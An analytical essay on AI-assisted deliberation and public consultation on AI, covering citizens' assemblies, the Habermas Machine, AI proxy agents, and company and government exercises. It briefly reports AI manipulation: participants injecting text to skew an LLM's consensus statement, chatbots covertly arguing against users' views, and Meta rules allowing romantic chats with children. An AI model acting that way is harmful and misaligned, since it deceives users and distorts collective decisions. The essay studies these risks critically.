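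Unlike elected politicians, members of an assembly never have to face voters. Each adult's equal chance of being selected is also very small. If France held ten assemblies of 150 people every year, an adult would have roughly a 1 in 550 chance of serving at some point over 60 years. People who can't leave a job or a sick relative for several weekends have an even smaller chance.

Landemore's argument works better for a system of assemblies that the public has approved and whose decisions outsiders can challenge than for a single assembly that a government or company sets up. Voters could approve such a system in a referendum. They would then be agreeing to a way of making decisions, much as they do when they accept an election that their candidate loses.

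## Who controls the question, the evidence and the discussion

An interest group can capture an open vote by signing up its own voters, real or fake. Choosing participants by lottery makes that much harder. But somebody still has to pay for a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll, write its question, choose its experts, moderate its discussions, draft its conclusions and announce the result. Anyone who controls one of these jobs may be able to steer the outcome without changing who takes part.

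### Who pays

In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which studies ethical questions in medicine, ran a citizens' jury (a small citizens' assembly) on assisted dying in England. According to its *Project FAQs*, the council commissioned a research agency to design and moderate the jury, and the Sortition Foundation recruited the members by lottery.

The jury was chosen by lottery but still faced accusations of bias. An article in the left-wing newspaper the Morning Star pointed out that the council's director used to run Compassion in Dying, a charity founded by the campaign group Dignity in Dying, and that the charity's former chair sat on the council. It also raised the history of the donor behind the project's six-figure grant.

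To limit the donor's influence on the jurors, the council appointed an independent advisory board and a separate group to advise on the balance of the evidence, it told The Canary, a news website. The council also removed an adviser who had tweeted in favour of assisted suicide, according to Right To Life UK, which campaigns against it. So it seems to help if critics know who the advisers are and can object early.

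None of this settles whether the money influenced the result. The jury backed a change in the law, as did most people in British opinion polls, so the result would probably have been much the same with or without the sponsor's influence. A result that the sponsor disliked would be better evidence of independence.

### Who frames the question

Whoever writes the question can rule out some answers before anyone meets. In Anthis, Burke and colleagues' *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants divided a budget among four priorities that the researchers had chosen. On privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Participants could move money between the four but could not ask for a bigger budget or a ban. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a company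 could use the same format to exclude an option it doesn't want.

Organisers can also mislead people about how their answer will be used. In Equality by Lot's *First hand testimony from the UK assisted dying citizen jury* (2024), a juror complained that the organisers had presented the jury as deciding, when other people were making the decisions elsewhere. The juror had no criticism of how the organisers presented the evidence.

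One safeguard is to ask participants an open question, though this seems to work best when the subject is narrow, such as British Columbia's voting system. France asked a much broader question, which led to the long list of proposals from which the government could pick. Ostbelgien's standing council goes further by choosing the subjects itself, which at least stops the government from avoiding awkward ones.

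### Who picks the experts

The Nuffield Council appointed four experts to check that the jury's information was balanced and accurate. Right To Life UK objected that none of them opposed assisted dying in principle. The group is not neutral, but it has a point. Someone who accepts assisted dying in principle can list the arguments against it but may not notice if the strongest one is missing. Jurors' satisfaction with the evidence doesn't show that it was complete either, because they wouldn't notice the absence of an argument they had never heard.

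The obvious safeguard is to let each side make its own case. South Korea did this in the sourcebook for its poll on two nuclear reactors, and the result went against the government's policy. That suggests the government had not rigged the evidence, though this is only one case. Doing the same for frontier AI would be harder, since many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that built them.

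### Who moderates

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested what happens when moderators take sides. A class of 107 students discussed options for their own writing and exam requirements in groups of about five, then voted. Randomly chosen moderators made a few remarks in favour of one option, while the others stayed neutral. The remarks had a substantial effect on the students, and Spada and Vreeland warn that interest groups could hijack a deliberation this way. The study covered a single class, but the students had a real stake in the result.

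A single biased moderator can do little damage to a large deliberative poll. If the poll has 50 groups, and one moderator wins over an extra fifth of their group, the overall result moves by only 0.4 percentage points. If the firm that trains all 50 moderators has the same bias, the result could move by 20 percentage points.

Because a deliberative poll assigns people to groups at random, organisers can check whether one moderator's group moved much further than the rest. This is a weak test. In a group of 12 drawn from an evenly split public, support will typically differ from 50 per cent by about 14 points by chance, so only a very large bias would stand out. The check also can't detect a bias that all the moderators share.

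### Who drafts, and who announces the result

An assembly produces a joint text, and its staff often write much of it, so they could slant it. A deliberative poll avoids this risk because it has no joint text. To reduce the risk, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics first published its jury's main votes and recommendations in the jurors' own words and left the analysis for a later report. A government can still reword the text afterwards, as Ireland's did with its assembly's amendments.

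Members can also meet again to judge what the sponsor has done with their advice. France's assembly did this and gave the government a low score. The public could then compare the government's account with the members' own, but the score did not lead the government to restore the measures it had weakened.

It is easier to test whether members can correct a draft before voting on it. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which an AI did the drafting.

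### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a system built by Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people would reach agreement if they could reason together under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. The members never spoke to each other. For each question, the process took about 15 minutes:

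1. Each member privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predictions as votes and showed the group the leading drafts.
3. The members ranked the drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts. The members ranked these too, then chose between the old winner and the new one.

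Members preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might like whatever they see last, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people, in which some of the revised statements ignored the criticisms. Members preferred the statements that used the criticisms. This is good evidence that letting members correct a draft improves it, and the same safeguard should help when a human writes the draft.

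The researchers also compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, one member chosen at random received some training and the promise of a bonus, and wrote a statement for the other five. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, and the machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), which raised their ratings. Even allowing for length, members agreed more with the machine's statements.

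The machine's statements reflected minority views. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held the minority view, which received a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

In a final test, 200 people who resembled the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused these shifts. But the participants heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts. A minority view therefore became a majority one after about 15 minutes without anyone testing the claims behind it, which is a weak basis for changing a law.

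### Problems with AI mediators

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) propose using the system with 1,000 people by seating them at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine these statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. Participants could check the text at every level, whereas hardly anyone could check a single statement drawn from 1,000 opinions. They also warn that a system trained to maximise approval might produce bland statements.

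Ordinary language models may do worse than one trained for the task. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 of them on 3,000 written opinions and found that their summaries consistently under-represented minority views. Participants can also write text to manipulate the model that drafts a consensus statement. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), such text can skew the statement towards one view, though defences substantially reduce the problem.

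An AI mediator may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This would be a bigger problem in an assembly on AI than in one on healthcare, because many of the people on one side of the question would stay away.

Some critics reject the goal of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that building a system to do this may conflict with real deliberation, because Habermas never said that discussion should be steered towards consensus. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement fairly, and that people may endorse it for that reason.

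The more practical worry is who controls the AI mediator. One mediator would serve every group, so any bias in it would affect all of them, as would the bias of a firm that trained all the moderators. An assembly deciding what Google may do with its models should not let a Google system write the assembly's conclusions.

### Chatbots between sessions

Some members of an assembly will ask a chatbot about the subject when they go home between sessions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such a conversation can be. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, some of them world champions, moved people by 8.3 points. The AI moved them by 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had chosen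 the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. People could barely tell whether the claims were true. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but an assembly usually votes much sooner than that.

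In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a far smaller effect in everyday use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 point, which could easily be chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

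The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone, because it mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned. Users who did see its arguments still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument.

The two studies are compatible, but the first is a better guide to what might happen in an assembly, because members have a reason to raise the subject themselves. The closest match to an assembly is a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before their main one. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion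 and half as much as the open conversation. About 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later.

Suppose a third of an assembly's members each have one conversation with a chatbot that argues for the same side every time, and each conversation is as persuasive as the open conversation about basic income. The assembly's vote would move by about 7 points. In Ireland's assembly, 57 per cent of members voted to let parliament decide the law on abortion, so a shift that large could have erased the majority. The real effect would probably be smaller, because members also hear from experts and each other.

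Organisers can't take away members' phones, but they can offer a better assistant that answers briefly from evidence both sides have checked. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment supports keeping the answers short, though people who talked to the restricted AI also felt they had learned less. Organisers could also publish the assistant's instructions and have outsiders test its answers for bias.

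### Agents that stand in for people

AI mediators save the organisers time, but participants still have to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) makes this point and proposes that people send AI representatives to deliberate in their place. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a similar idea on 746 Americans in November 2026.

An AI agent interviewed each participant about an AI policy question. It then spoke for that person in a discussion with four other agents, which represented invented people. Meanwhile, another AI drafted a budget and revised it as the agents talked. Each participant also tried joining the discussion themselves and, separately, being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the budget alone.

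Participants rated the direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and on perceived fairness they closed 82 per cent. These percentages slightly overstate how well the agents did, because on the 10-point scale they closed only about half the gap. The direct discussion was also with AI agents, so the experiment does not compare agents with a conversation among people.

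Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. But people may not notice what an agent leaves out, and the researchers had no independent measure of what each participant would have said. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough one. A language model read a 45-minute interview with each person and predicted that person's position on three employment policies. It was right 82 per cent of the time on average.

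An accurate agent could still be unfair to other people. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the budget if their instructions told them to write at length or cooperate less. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those running on four rival models. People with a better model, or a prompt that made their agent pushier, would therefore get more say than others, whereas ballots in an election count equally. Limiting length and giving everyone the same model would fix part of this, though the organiser would then have to choose the model.

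It matters whether an agent represents a real person. People can authorise an agent much as they appoint a proxy, and it seems fair to hold them to the result if they knew the question, could see what the agent said and could overrule it before the decision. An invented person can't consent, because nobody exists to refuse or to live with the outcome. Invented people also seem too easy to satisfy. When Anthis and colleagues had agents write policies for them in 1,000 open-ended discussions, the invented people were satisfied so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to dividing a budget partly to produce some disagreement.

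Simulating a real person without asking them doesn't produce consent either. A bank may predict that a customer would approve a payment, but it still has to ask. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, add that people have to take part themselves to get the benefits of deliberation, such as changing their minds. After a direct discussion, participants in Anthis and colleagues' study shifted about 15 per cent of their own budgets on average. An agent that works from an earlier interview may go on defending a view that its owner would have dropped. Simulations could still help find objections before an assembly meets, as long as nobody counts them as votes.

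### Getting the losers to accept a decision

Political scientists call the losing side's acceptance of a decision "losers' consent". In April 2026, Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could increase it. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and told every participant that the majority had voted the other way on each one.

Some participants first gave a 45-minute voice interview to an AI. Some saw a chart of other people's predicted positions and could click on a person to hear parts of that person's interview. Others did both or neither. Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the chart trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect. There was weaker evidence that they were also more willing to abide by the decisions, which is closer to what losers' consent means (an effect of 0.34, with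 a p-value of 0.06).

Giving an interview made people feel more heard, but it also seemed to make them harder to satisfy. Among those who had given one, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took losing harder. If so, members of an assembly, who give up whole weekends, might take it even harder. The study was small, and nobody's wages depended on the result.

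The researchers created false majorities by choosing which people to show on the chart, so that each participant appeared to have lost. A supporter of the higher minimum wage, for example, saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. One participant suspected that the percentages were invented, but then heard their own recording on the chart and decided, correctly, that the profiles were genuine, although the selection was unfair. A dishonest organiser could use the same display to win consent for a decision that most people had voted against, and hearing real voices would make the deception more convincing. To prevent this, organisers would have to let independent auditors check the full count and the way the people on display were chosen.

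## What AI companies and governments have already asked the public

Facebook ended its user votes in 2012. Ten years later the company, now called Meta, began asking the public for advice again, and other AI companies and several governments have since done the same. Most of them chose their participants instead of holding an open vote, and kept control over what to ask and what to do with the answers.

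The table covers the main exercises on AI. One of the organisers, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), is a nonprofit that tries to give the public a say in how technology develops. The sample sizes for Meta's forums come from Meta, and the last column is based mostly on the organisers' own statements.

| Exercise | Who ran it and paid | Who took part | Question | Main answers | What changed |
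|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, October 2023 | Meta paid, and Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team helped run it | 1,545 members of survey panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How should chatbots treat users? | They may remember past conversations if users know, but should stick to friendly companionship | User notices, rules on memory, a more neutral default |
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic, with CIP | About 1,000 Americans | What rules should a chatbot follow? | 75 principles | A research model, and later one principle for Claude |
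| Democratic inputs grants, 2023 | OpenAI paid ten outside teams | Varied by team | How could the public help set rules for AI? | Ten trial methods | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work |
| Taiwan's assembly, March 2024 | The digital ministry, with Stanford | About 450 people, after random text messages | How can AI help against false information? | Platforms should do more to check content | A law that July made platforms verify advertisers |
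| Belgium's panel, early 2024 | The Belgian government | 60 people chosen by lottery | What should the EU do about AI? | Use it, but keep people in control | Little, as the EU had already agreed its AI Act |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | CIP | About 1,000 people a round, in dozens of countries | What do people want from AI? | Varied by round | Fed into CIP's work on AI agents |
| Meta forum, October 2024 | Meta, with Stanford | 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How personal should AI agents be? | They may remember users who can see and control this | Meta names no change |
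| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four chatbot answers is best? | Mostly agreed with OpenAI's rules | Some changes to those rules |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | Stanford, with six companies | 503 people in the US and India | How should AI agents be used? | For low-risk tasks, with user approval for riskier ones | Meta names no change |
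| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | Civic Genius, for the county council | 29 residents chosen by lottery | How should the county use AI? | 35 recommendations | The council said it would consider them |

### Meta's forums

Meta's first forum, in 2022, asked 257 people about climate misinformation. Another that year brought together more than 6,300 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual worlds, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta says this forum directly contributed to one new feature, an automatic speech detection tool called "mute assist".

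In October 2023 Meta consulted the public about AI chatbots. Participants discussed 38 proposals by video over a weekend, in small groups moderated by software. Stanford ran the event as a deliberative poll, but the sample was not truly random. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) explains that the sample came from the polling firm YouGov, whose panel members sign up to answer surveys. YouGov interviewed 16,344 of them, and 9.4 per cent of those took part. That is close to the rate in the Texas electricity polls, but everyone YouGov interviewed had already volunteered for its panel.

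This self-selection shows in the results. Before the event, about 60 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. A few months later, the Pew Research Center found that only 23 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The two questions differ slightly, but that can't explain most of the gap, and weighting by age, gender, race and education wouldn't close it. Chang and colleagues seem too confident in saying that the results apply to each country's general population. Users and non-users gave broadly similar answers, which makes the bias matter less, though non-users were usually more cautious.

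In each country, 73 to 78 per cent of participants ended up wanting companies to train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship. Only about 37 per cent thought that informed users should be able to have romantic relationships with chatbots.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the forum's results guided the company's notices to users and its approach to chatbot memory, and helped its designers decide on a more neutral default for AI agents. Meta probably welcomed some of this advice, since a chatbot that remembers its users is also a more attractive product.

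The list does not mention the advice on companionship. *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) describes internal Meta rules, revealed by Reuters in August 2025, that had allowed the company's chatbots to have such conversations. Meta has since changed them. The forum asked about users in general, but people who mostly opposed chatbot romance for informed users are unlikely to have wanted it for children. Meta's original rules contradicted the clear advice it had received from participants in four countries.

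A reporter from Democracy Technologies, a news site, watched Meta's 2023 forum and found that Meta had made no agreement with participants about what would happen afterward. Some participants did not understand why Meta was consulting them. Stanford later announced that Meta would publish more about how it used the results, and that Stanford would call participants from every past forum to update them. Meta now has a page for each forum on AI, but Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* contains findings and no resulting decision.

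Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash all took part in the 2025 forum. A company that follows costly advice alone may lose customers to rivals that ignore it. A joint forum could in principle solve this problem, but the companies would have to agree to act together. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, executives from Cohere and Meta welcomed the forum without promising to adopt anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest models, were not among the six companies. Stanford says more companies will join the 2026 forum.

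### How Anthropic turned public statements into training

Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, went further than the others in one respect, because it used the public's words directly to train a model. Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of written principles, and wanted to know what would happen if the public wrote one. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes the aim as capturing the public's "collective wisdom and values". The process had four steps.

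1. Anthropic and CIP recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region. On Polis, an online discussion tool, they voted on each other's statements about how AI should behave and added their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. Polis sorted participants into groups that voted alike and found two. The researchers kept statements that were popular in both, so that the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. They also removed duplicates and irrelevant statements.
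3. They rewrote the remaining statements as 75 instructions for choosing between two answers. A statement that AI should be honest, for example, would become an instruction to choose the more honest answer.
4. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to these principles. Then a model compared pairs of answers, using the principles to pick the better one, and further training rewarded the kind of answer it picked.

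About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on balanced information and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another, in the same way, on its own constitution, so that any difference between the models would come from the principles.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. Their political leanings were similar too. The main difference was that the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability.

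This is good evidence that a company can let outsiders write a model's principles without making the model worse, but weaker evidence of public control. The researchers decided which statements to keep and how to word them. Participants voted without prior briefing or discussion, so the principles reflect first impressions more than considered views. The model was also for research, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public one, though in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from the experiment.

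### OpenAI's grants and rulebook

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to invent and try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It then set up its own team to build on their work. OpenAI did not promise to follow the decisions those methods produced.

By 2025 OpenAI was seeking public views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people each reviewed five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choice. Participants did not read the Spec. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers, based on the model's interpretation of the Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience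 and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure probably overstates public support for the Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model that did the ranking had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training, regardless of what the Spec said. OpenAI also chose the requests, and all participants had to read English.

OpenAI's researchers and an AI system then looked for changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to participants' views. Internal reviewers adopted some of these changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had fair reasons for not always adopting the majority's view. For example, someone who likes one persuasive political answer may not have considered what happens if a campaign sends millions of them. But OpenAI never went back to ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what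 they meant, or whether its objections would change their minds. In a deliberative poll, participants would have heard those objections before they answered.

Some rules in the Spec take priority over others. OpenAI wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-priority rules, so the public had less influence over the more important ones.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in work like this "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a lot to expect from a survey, because OpenAI's staff can set aside the results.

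### Assemblies and polls for governments

Taiwan's online assembly has the best claim to have changed a law. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, chose about 450 of the people who volunteered, and had them discuss online misinformation using Stanford's video platform. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring large platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. Fraudulent advertisements had often used faked videos of celebrities. Audrey Tang, the digital minister during the assembly, credits it with showing that the public would support strict rules. But the government was already worried about these advertisements, so the assembly may have made the law easier to pass without being the reason for it.

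Belgium consulted its citizens too late to have the same effect. In early 2024, while Belgium chaired meetings of EU governments, a panel of 60 people met over three weekends to set out a vision for AI in Europe. EU negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, though the panel could still comment on how governments should apply it.

In October 2025 Stanford held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which regulates software that helps make decisions about people. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people took part across the country and 52 in Colorado. Even a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the Colorado results could reliably show only large majorities.

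### What governments did with written comments

Governments more often ask for written comments, which anyone may send. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations on AI and judged that none of the governments had really responded to what people wrote.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | A national plan for ethical AI | AI models that anyone can download |
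| Time allowed | About nine weeks in 2023 | Nine days in 2024 | About five weeks in 2024 |
| Comments | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Government's response | A report linking concerns to actions | A final plan six days after the deadline | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it |

The American consultation drew about one comment per million people, while ICANN's election drew about 90 votes per million internet users. The low response was partly due to the consultation's form, which had nine main questions and 52 further ones. Most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments and used relevant ones, but its final plan kept the structure and content of the draft.

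The verdict on Australia seems harsh. The government held public meetings as well as asking for comments, and it explained how people's concerns had led it to set up a temporary group of experts, so it did respond to the public, though only modestly. The criticism of Colombia is easier to accept, because six days is very little time to reconsider a national plan.

### Twenty-nine people in Snohomish County

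Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held what the organisers call the first civic assembly (another name for a citizens' assembly) on AI policy in the United States. The assembly grew out of 2025 reporting by the radio station KNKX and Cascade PBS, which revealed that officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and even draft policy (KNKX, *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026). Two members of the county council then sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly.

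Civic Genius, part of the National Civic League, mailed 15,000 invitations to a civic assembly on AI guidelines for local government. It delivered about 250 more by hand to social services, to reach people without a permanent address. These figures come from *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy. Participants received $500 each and met for three weekends.

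Sources disagree about how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* give 40, while KNKX and Mehr Demokratie give 29. The voting figures suggest 29. A recommendation needed 80 per cent to pass, and one that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments failed with 79 per cent. Twenty-three votes out of 29 is 79 per cent, but no number of votes out of 40 rounds to that figure. If 29 people voted, the recommendation fell one vote short. Perhaps 40 people accepted and 11 dropped out, which would be a much higher dropout rate than in the deliberative polls in Dallas and South Korea.

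The 35 recommendations that passed were practical. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they used AI to answer emails, and a new board to oversee the county's systems. KNKX found people on both sides who had changed their minds. One member had hoped to stop the county from using AI at all, but came to see its value for services such as translation.

Some members felt that the organisers had defined the subject too narrowly. Jessica Rhodes, who works at a primary school, said the facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them to the report as an appendix. The head of Civic Genius replied that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controlled.

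But the county did control part of this subject. In June, before the assembly had presented its report, the council used emergency powers to pause new data centres for at least six months (Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). It had asked residents how its staff should use AI, but it made this larger decision on its own.

The Snohomish County Council had agreed beforehand to respond to the civic assembly on AI, which is more than Meta promised in 2023. In July the council formally recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but it has not committed to adopting the recommendations.

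### Has the public decided on training, release or pace?

None of these exercises let the public decide whether a company should train a more powerful model, when it should release one, or how fast it should develop the next. Most concerned how chatbots and agents should behave. Anthropic's experiment came closest to letting the public decide about training, because the public's principles shaped what a model learned, but Anthropic would have trained its models anyway.

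The American consultation did concern the release of models. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and run the model, and the company can't take it back. NTIA, the agency that had handed management of the internet's names to ICANN in 1998, asked whether the government should restrict such releases. Many of the anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and NTIA's report advised against restrictions for the time being. Officials decided what to recommend and did not explain how they had used the comments, which may or may not have influenced their advice.

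The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Weval, a collection of tests that measure, among other things, how well models handle different cultures. CIP's *Democracy and AI* says that such tests influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025. This is plausible, because a company that learns of a serious fault just before a launch may want to fix it first, but the company still decides when to release the model.

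On pace, the nearest thing to a public decision was Snohomish County's pause on data centres, and elected councillors made it.

There are innocent reasons for asking mainly about behaviour. After an hour's discussion, most people can judge whether a chatbot should flirt with its users, whereas a decision to release a model may depend on confidential test results. Companies can also change a chatbot's default tone easily. Still, Meta says that a good subject for a forum is significant, involves difficult trade-offs and affects more than one product. A general rule on how much risk a company may take when it releases a model would meet all three conditions.

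### Practice for democracy or a substitute for it?

Organisers defend these exercises partly as practice. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped run Meta's forums, concluded that the forums were feasible and produced concrete recommendations. The consultancy had an interest in saying so, but the forums do show that thousands of people in dozens of countries can discuss a technical subject online. Taiwan's government used the same Stanford platform, so work funded by a company can also be useful to a democracy.

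Organisers also say that advice a company sometimes follows is better than no advice. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* argues that companies are already making choices about AI agents by default, and that laboratories should not make them alone. This reasoning seems right, though limited. Users of Meta's chatbots, for example, are probably a little better informed about their data because of the 2023 forum.

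Critics reply that consultation can make a company's decisions look democratic while the company keeps all the power. The policy analyst Sherry Arnstein made the classic version of this argument in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which classed consultation as tokenism if nothing guarantees that anyone will act on the public's views. Canning Malkin, who studies global citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that the choice of agenda raises the question of "who ultimately has power". Meta's staff and Stanford together set the agenda for Meta's 2023 forum.

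This criticism has some force because of how organisers describe their work. When Stanford announced the 2025 forum, it wrote of "putting everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents". But the participants answered a questionnaire, and the companies made the decisions. A reader who took the announcement literally might think the public already had a say and a law was less necessary.

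No government seems to have dropped a rule on AI because a company held a public forum. A forum that changes nothing also doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may listen carefully and still disagree.

The defence that these exercises are practice for something more democratic is easier to test. If it were true, later exercises should give participants more power than earlier ones. Between 2022 and 2025, other companies joined Meta's forums, the forums covered new subjects, and more was disclosed about them. But participants in 2025 had no more right to have their advice followed, or even answered, than those in 2022.

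Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can voluntarily give up some power. Meta set up the board in 2020 and funds it through an irrevocable trust. The board rules on whether particular posts should stay up, and Meta has pledged to obey those rulings unless doing so would break the law. Its members are lawyers, journalists and former politicians, rather than people chosen by lottery or elected by users. The board can also make recommendations, which Meta may refuse. In 2023 it recommended suspending the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had posted videos threatening his opponents with violence, and Meta declined. The public's advice on AI has so far been non-binding, like these recommendations.

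## A worldwide assembly: the 2021 trial and the proposals for AI

Companies in several countries build frontier AI, so a national assembly can represent only some of the people their decisions affect. A worldwide assembly could in principle represent all of them. The first attempt at one was the 2021 Global Assembly, where about 100 people from 49 countries met by video to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed an assembly of this kind to set the pace of frontier AI development.

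### Drawing 100 people from the whole world

A national assembly can post invitations to randomly chosen addresses, but nobody has an address list for the world, so the organisers chose locations by lottery before they looked for people. Mellier and Wilson, who helped run the assembly, describe four steps in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023), as do Curato, Chalaye and colleagues in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report* (2023).

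1. A computer picked 100 points on the map at random, using NASA's population data to make crowded areas more likely to get a point than empty ones.
2. Near each point, the organisers recruited a local organisation to act as "community host".
3. Each host looked for four to six candidates within 200 kilometres, by knocking on doors or approaching people in the street. Together the hosts found 675.
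4. A second lottery chose one candidate for each point, with quotas for age, gender, education and whether they thought climate change was a global crisis.

The members matched the world's population closely on these measures. Half were women, for example, and 17 per cent were 60 or over, compared with 18 per cent of the world's people aged 15 and above. Ninety-nine people took part, and all but one stayed to the end.

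The hosts' search for candidates was the weakest step. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, but Curato and colleagues found that some members were friends of their hosts or had worked with them. COVID-19 lockdowns stopped many hosts from knocking on doors. One host in a Latin American city said that recruits had to be people the host already knew, because approaching strangers was too dangerous. So although the locations were chosen at random, in some of them a person who knew a local campaign group had a much better chance of being recruited than a neighbour who didn't. Such people probably cared more about the climate than most.

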